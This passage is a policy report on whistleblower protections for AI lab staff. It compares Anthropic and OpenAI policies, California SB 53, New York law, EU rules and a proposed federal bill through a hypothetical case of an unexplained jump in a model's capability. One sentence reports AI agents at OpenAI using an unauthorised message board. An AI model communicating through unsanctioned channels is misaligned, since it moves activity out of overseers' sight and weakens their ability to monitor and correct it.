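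The following month the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before telling federal authorities anything confidential, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays to successful informants. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to the agency, so such terms would break existing law. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Even if the complaint was right, the SEC would be an odd place to report an alarming model, since it would mainly consider whether the company had misled investors.

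OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. He said on a podcast that he had received a warning after sending directors a memo about weak security. He said OpenAI later fired him for showing three outside researchers a safety planning document, from which he had removed anything sensitive. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation" and disputed his description of its security.

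If an employee warns the board and also shares a document outside the company, the employer can cite the sharing as the reason for dismissal even if the real reason was the warning, and outsiders can't tell which it was. A whistleblower law therefore has to specify what the employee and the employer must each prove.

### A formal report at Anthropic

In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower one, which covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

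Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes two less formal channels: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety concerns. A researcher who is puzzled by a test result would normally post in the forum or write to a team lead. Either route is quick and reaches people who know the model, but neither obliges anyone to open an investigation, and the team lead may be the person who decided to wait.

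A formal report goes through more steps. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, describes the first three, and the policy's 2026 version covers what the board hears:

1. An employee or director reports a suspected breach. Research partners and outside evaluators seem to be able to do so too.
2. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan. If it concerns the officer's own conduct, it goes to the company's president.
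3. Someone who wants to stay anonymous can use a platform run by an outside company, NAVEX.
4. Anthropic investigates. The board gets quarterly updates, and prompt notice if an investigation substantiates a material risk.

The choice of recipient is a weakness. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together decide whether a model is safe enough to develop or release, so an employee who thinks they misjudged a model would by default complain to one of them. The president in December 2025 was Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. An outside director would be more independent, though probably slower and less expert.

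The policy's scope is a bigger problem for an employee who has seen a surprising capability, because such a capability is not in itself a breach. Managers who put off deciding whether a model is significantly riskier may not have broken the policy either. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles illegal conduct and other misconduct under separate policies that it had not published.

Anthropic committed to monitor how well the policy works and to have people inside and outside the company review it. AIWI called Anthropic the first frontier AI company to make such a commitment publicly.

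### OpenAI's broader policy

The policy OpenAI (2026) adopted in January lists "emerging risk from new model capabilities" among its examples of safety concerns that staff should raise. It applies to contractors as well as employees, and managers must promptly escalate the concerns they hear.

OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns through ordinary discussion first, since judging them often takes a lot of context. If that doesn't work, staff can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous "Integrity Line". Compliance consults experts and can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, not whether the decision was correct. This is a sensible check when managers have kept a finding to themselves.

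OpenAI's process for safety concerns is looser than its process for misconduct such as fraud or harassment. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern, so a report about a fast-improving model could wait longer than one about fraud. It also says that the safety review is not a formal investigation.

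Staff may also report to outside authorities, including Congress and California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. But leaking confidential information to journalists counts as misconduct.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. The policy had been in force for more than four months when a team at OpenAI noticed agents using an unauthorised message board in late May. OpenAI has not said whether anyone on the team used the policy to report this. A good policy can't help much if the people who see something odd don't think of it as a safety concern.

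Outsiders know less about whistleblowing policies at other labs. In December 2025, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published either no policy or only fragments of one.

### Who can speak under California law

A company policy protecting employees who report is a promise by the employer, and the employer usually also investigates whether it has kept that promise. If the protection is in law, the employee can bring a claim in court.

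California already protected any employee who reported a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 created new duties for labs, and employees can report breaches of those too. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an employee can now report a lab for ignoring its own safety framework, failing to report a critical safety incident or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

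SB 53 goes further for "covered employees", who can report some dangers even if nobody has broken the law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI says this could mean a few specialists or much of the staff, including anyone who works on information security, and expects that a court may have to decide.

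A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The employee doesn't have to be right, but the suspected danger has to meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, including its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough.

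The text of the law on FindLaw allows four kinds of recipient:

- California's attorney general, who also runs a hotline;
- a federal authority;
- someone with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist, however urgent the danger.

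If a lab punishes a covered employee, the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. In a case like Aschenbrenner's, the company would have to convince a court that it would have fired him over the shared document alone. The employee can also ask the court to block the punishment while the case continues. The state's fine is only $10,000 per violation, but an employee who wins can also recover damages and legal fees.

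Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Employees who use it get a monthly update, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except any who are accused of wrongdoing. This could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2022, when they depended on Altman and on chance conversations for news. But if only a dozen people had access to a model, managers might easily guess who made a report about it, and the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying to find out.

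San Francisco Public Press concluded that SB 53 doesn't protect employees who speak up before any harm occurs. That seems too harsh, since a covered employee can report a danger before it hurts anyone. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy makes the stronger criticism that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage a risk would cause.

New York's RAISE Act relies on the state's existing whistleblower law, which covers contractors as well as employees. That law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, without requiring that the danger could cause 50 casualties. It gives people who report a surprising capability better protection than California's law does, but most of the leading American labs are based in California.

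### The EU's reporting tool and the federal bill

In November 2025 the European Commission opened the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which lets people with a professional connection to a provider of a general-purpose AI model report directly to the AI Office. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names. Contractors and shareholders can use it too, as Pingen (2026) explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

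Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. Unlike SB 53, it sometimes protects people who go public. Employees may do so if they reported a breach and got no appropriate response in time, or if they have good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger or that the authorities would expose them to retaliation or let evidence disappear. This comes close to the fourth request in the 2024 letter, except that the law sets the conditions.

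But employees are protected only if their report concerns a breach of EU law. An employee who told the AI Office about an alarming ability in an unreleased model could not be sure of protection, even if the Office welcomed the news.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties proposed the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could allow someone to steal an advanced model, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

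The bill would protect employees who report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress or someone in authority at their own company. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies include reinstatement and double the lost pay. No contract could waive these rights. The bill also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which could cover a company that takes back a former employee's shares.

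The bill went to a Senate committee in 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section. In early December Congress was still working on the defence bill, and the protections had not become law.

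### An engineer with an unexplained result

Suppose an engineer maintains the training systems at a lab in San Francisco. An unreleased model's score on a test of biological weapons knowledge rises from 35% to 80% between two saved versions, and nobody can explain why. The engineer's manager wants to wait two months for the next full evaluation and tell no one else until then. The lab has broken no law and none of its own rules.

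| Regime | Does it cover the report? | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's noncompliance policy | Only if the engineer suspects a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president |
| OpenAI's policy | Yes | Compliance, which can go up to a board committee; outside authorities |
| California law | Uncertain, and probably not unless the engineer's job includes managing serious risks | Attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague who can act |
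| New York law | Possibly, if the engineer worked there | A superior or a public body |
| EU law | Only if the engineer suspects a breach of EU law | The AI Office or a national authority |
| Federal bill | Probably, if it became law | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a superior |

At OpenAI, the engineer could take the result to Compliance that day. At Anthropic, the engineer would naturally raise it in the general forum, and could use the formal channel only if the delay looked like a breach.

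SB 53 might not protect an engineer who maintains training systems. The engineer could tell a colleague on the safety team, who would almost certainly be a covered employee and could go to the attorney general. The colleague would still need to connect a test score with a danger to more than 50 people. That belief would be much easier to defend if the lab's biologists had said that the model now gives expert-level help. If the skill were hacking instead, the colleague might have no protected report to make, because the law covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight.

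An employee may have more protection for reporting a lab's false reassurance than for giving the original warning. If the lab published a statement that its models gave no meaningful help with biological weapons, the engineer could report the statement as misleading, and California law would protect that report regardless of the engineer's job.

The federal bill fits this case best, because it would protect a report that the lab had failed to respond appropriately to a danger. The lab could still argue that waiting two months for a proper test was an appropriate response, or that one unexplained score was not a "specific" danger. But the engineer would only need to reasonably believe otherwise.

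### If the result is a trade secret or classified

The score is probably a trade secret, since a competitor could use it to judge how good the next model will be. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets. SB 53 prevents a lab from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a report, but only if the report qualifies for protection.

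The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The engineer suspects no violation, so the immunity may not apply. The proposed whistleblower bill would override contracts, but it would protect only a "lawful act", and a lab could argue that revealing its secret was unlawful. EU law is clearer, because it makes disclosing a trade secret in a report lawful if the report meets the law's conditions.

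Under any of these laws, the engineer could reduce the danger by naming only the model and the kind of skill, and leaving officials to get the details from the lab.

Reporting classified information is riskier, because disclosing it to the wrong person can be a crime. The US government can generally classify only information it owns, produces or controls, so a test result isn't classified just because it is alarming. But it might be classified if the lab was working for an intelligence agency or had used the government's secret tests, as can happen under the CAISI agreements. The California attorney general's hotline would then be the wrong place to report it, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would make it safe to tell someone without clearance. The engineer would have to find an official cleared to hear it, such as an agency's inspector general.

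Even government staff may not learn about that route from the agreements they sign. Wagner (2026) reported in *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions* that an inspector general found the agreements lacked the required provisions on whistleblowers' rights. The Trump administration was then considering a standard non-disclosure agreement for the whole government. If the NSA goes ahead with security clearances for cryptography research, more lab employees may have to sign such agreements.

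### Wider protection and the fear of leaks

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor or board member. Legislators narrowed the protection to covered employees in the first week of September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. California's own panel of AI experts had recommended covering contractors and other outsiders. Federal laws for aviation, railways and the motor industry protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard. San Francisco Public Press compared the final version of SB 53 with these laws and found it weaker on every measure examined.

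Contractors are probably the most important omission from these protections. Labs often hire them to attack models or test for dangerous abilities, so a contractor may be the first person to see a surprising result. They can also be easier to dismiss than employees, since a lab can decline to renew a contract.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended a narrower law. He said that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the protection unfairly, and that the labs had a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets and not being "dragged in public or in private". The concern has some basis, because early results are often wrong, an employee may see only part of the evidence, and one detailed leak could help a rival or a criminal.

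These arguments are stronger against protecting public disclosure than against protecting confidential reports to an official. A contractor who tests a model already has confidential information about it, and reporting that information to the attorney general doesn't spread it much further. The reasonable-belief requirement also excludes people who have no grounds for their reports. California could cover contractors and drop the 50-casualty threshold without letting anyone publish a lab's research.

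It is harder to decide when the law should protect public disclosure. Without any such protection, an employee has no protected option left if officials ignore the warning, but if disclosure were always protected, labs would share information with fewer people and fewer employees could notice a problem. The EU's conditions are a reasonable compromise, although an employee can't be certain in advance that a court will agree the danger was imminent.

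For wider protection to work, someone must also be able to act on the report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal agency has established authority over these risks. CAISI could at least test the model, but its agreements with labs are voluntary.

### Reports and resignations in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company in a California court, claiming it fired him for raising safety concerns. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that he had repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in xAI's chatbot, Grok. He now runs an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). His claims are allegations, but the case may show how California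 courts treat AI employees who say they were punished for such warnings.

Sayidali and colleagues describe another disputed dismissal, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. As in Aschenbrenner's case, the two sides give incompatible reasons, and outsiders have little evidence to judge which is right.

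A researcher named Coxon instead went public when he left Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of work on model training there and at OpenAI. He posted his resignation letter on X, where it received more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with different views on AI to support the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). A confidential report would probably not have had that effect on Congress. But few resignations attract so much attention, and someone who resigns loses the access needed to see what the next model can do.

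No employee in these cases is known to have used a formal channel to report a surprising capability, though a channel that worked well might leave no public trace. Data from other industries is mixed. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, but so had people in 95% of the retaliation cases it documented. The second figure is high partly because a company can't easily punish someone for a complaint it doesn't know about. Employees still have good reason to record what they reported and when, and to get legal advice early.

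AIWI wants labs to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often people experience retaliation. Anthropic has informally given METR some information about how its channel is used, but as of December 2025 no AI company regularly published such figures.
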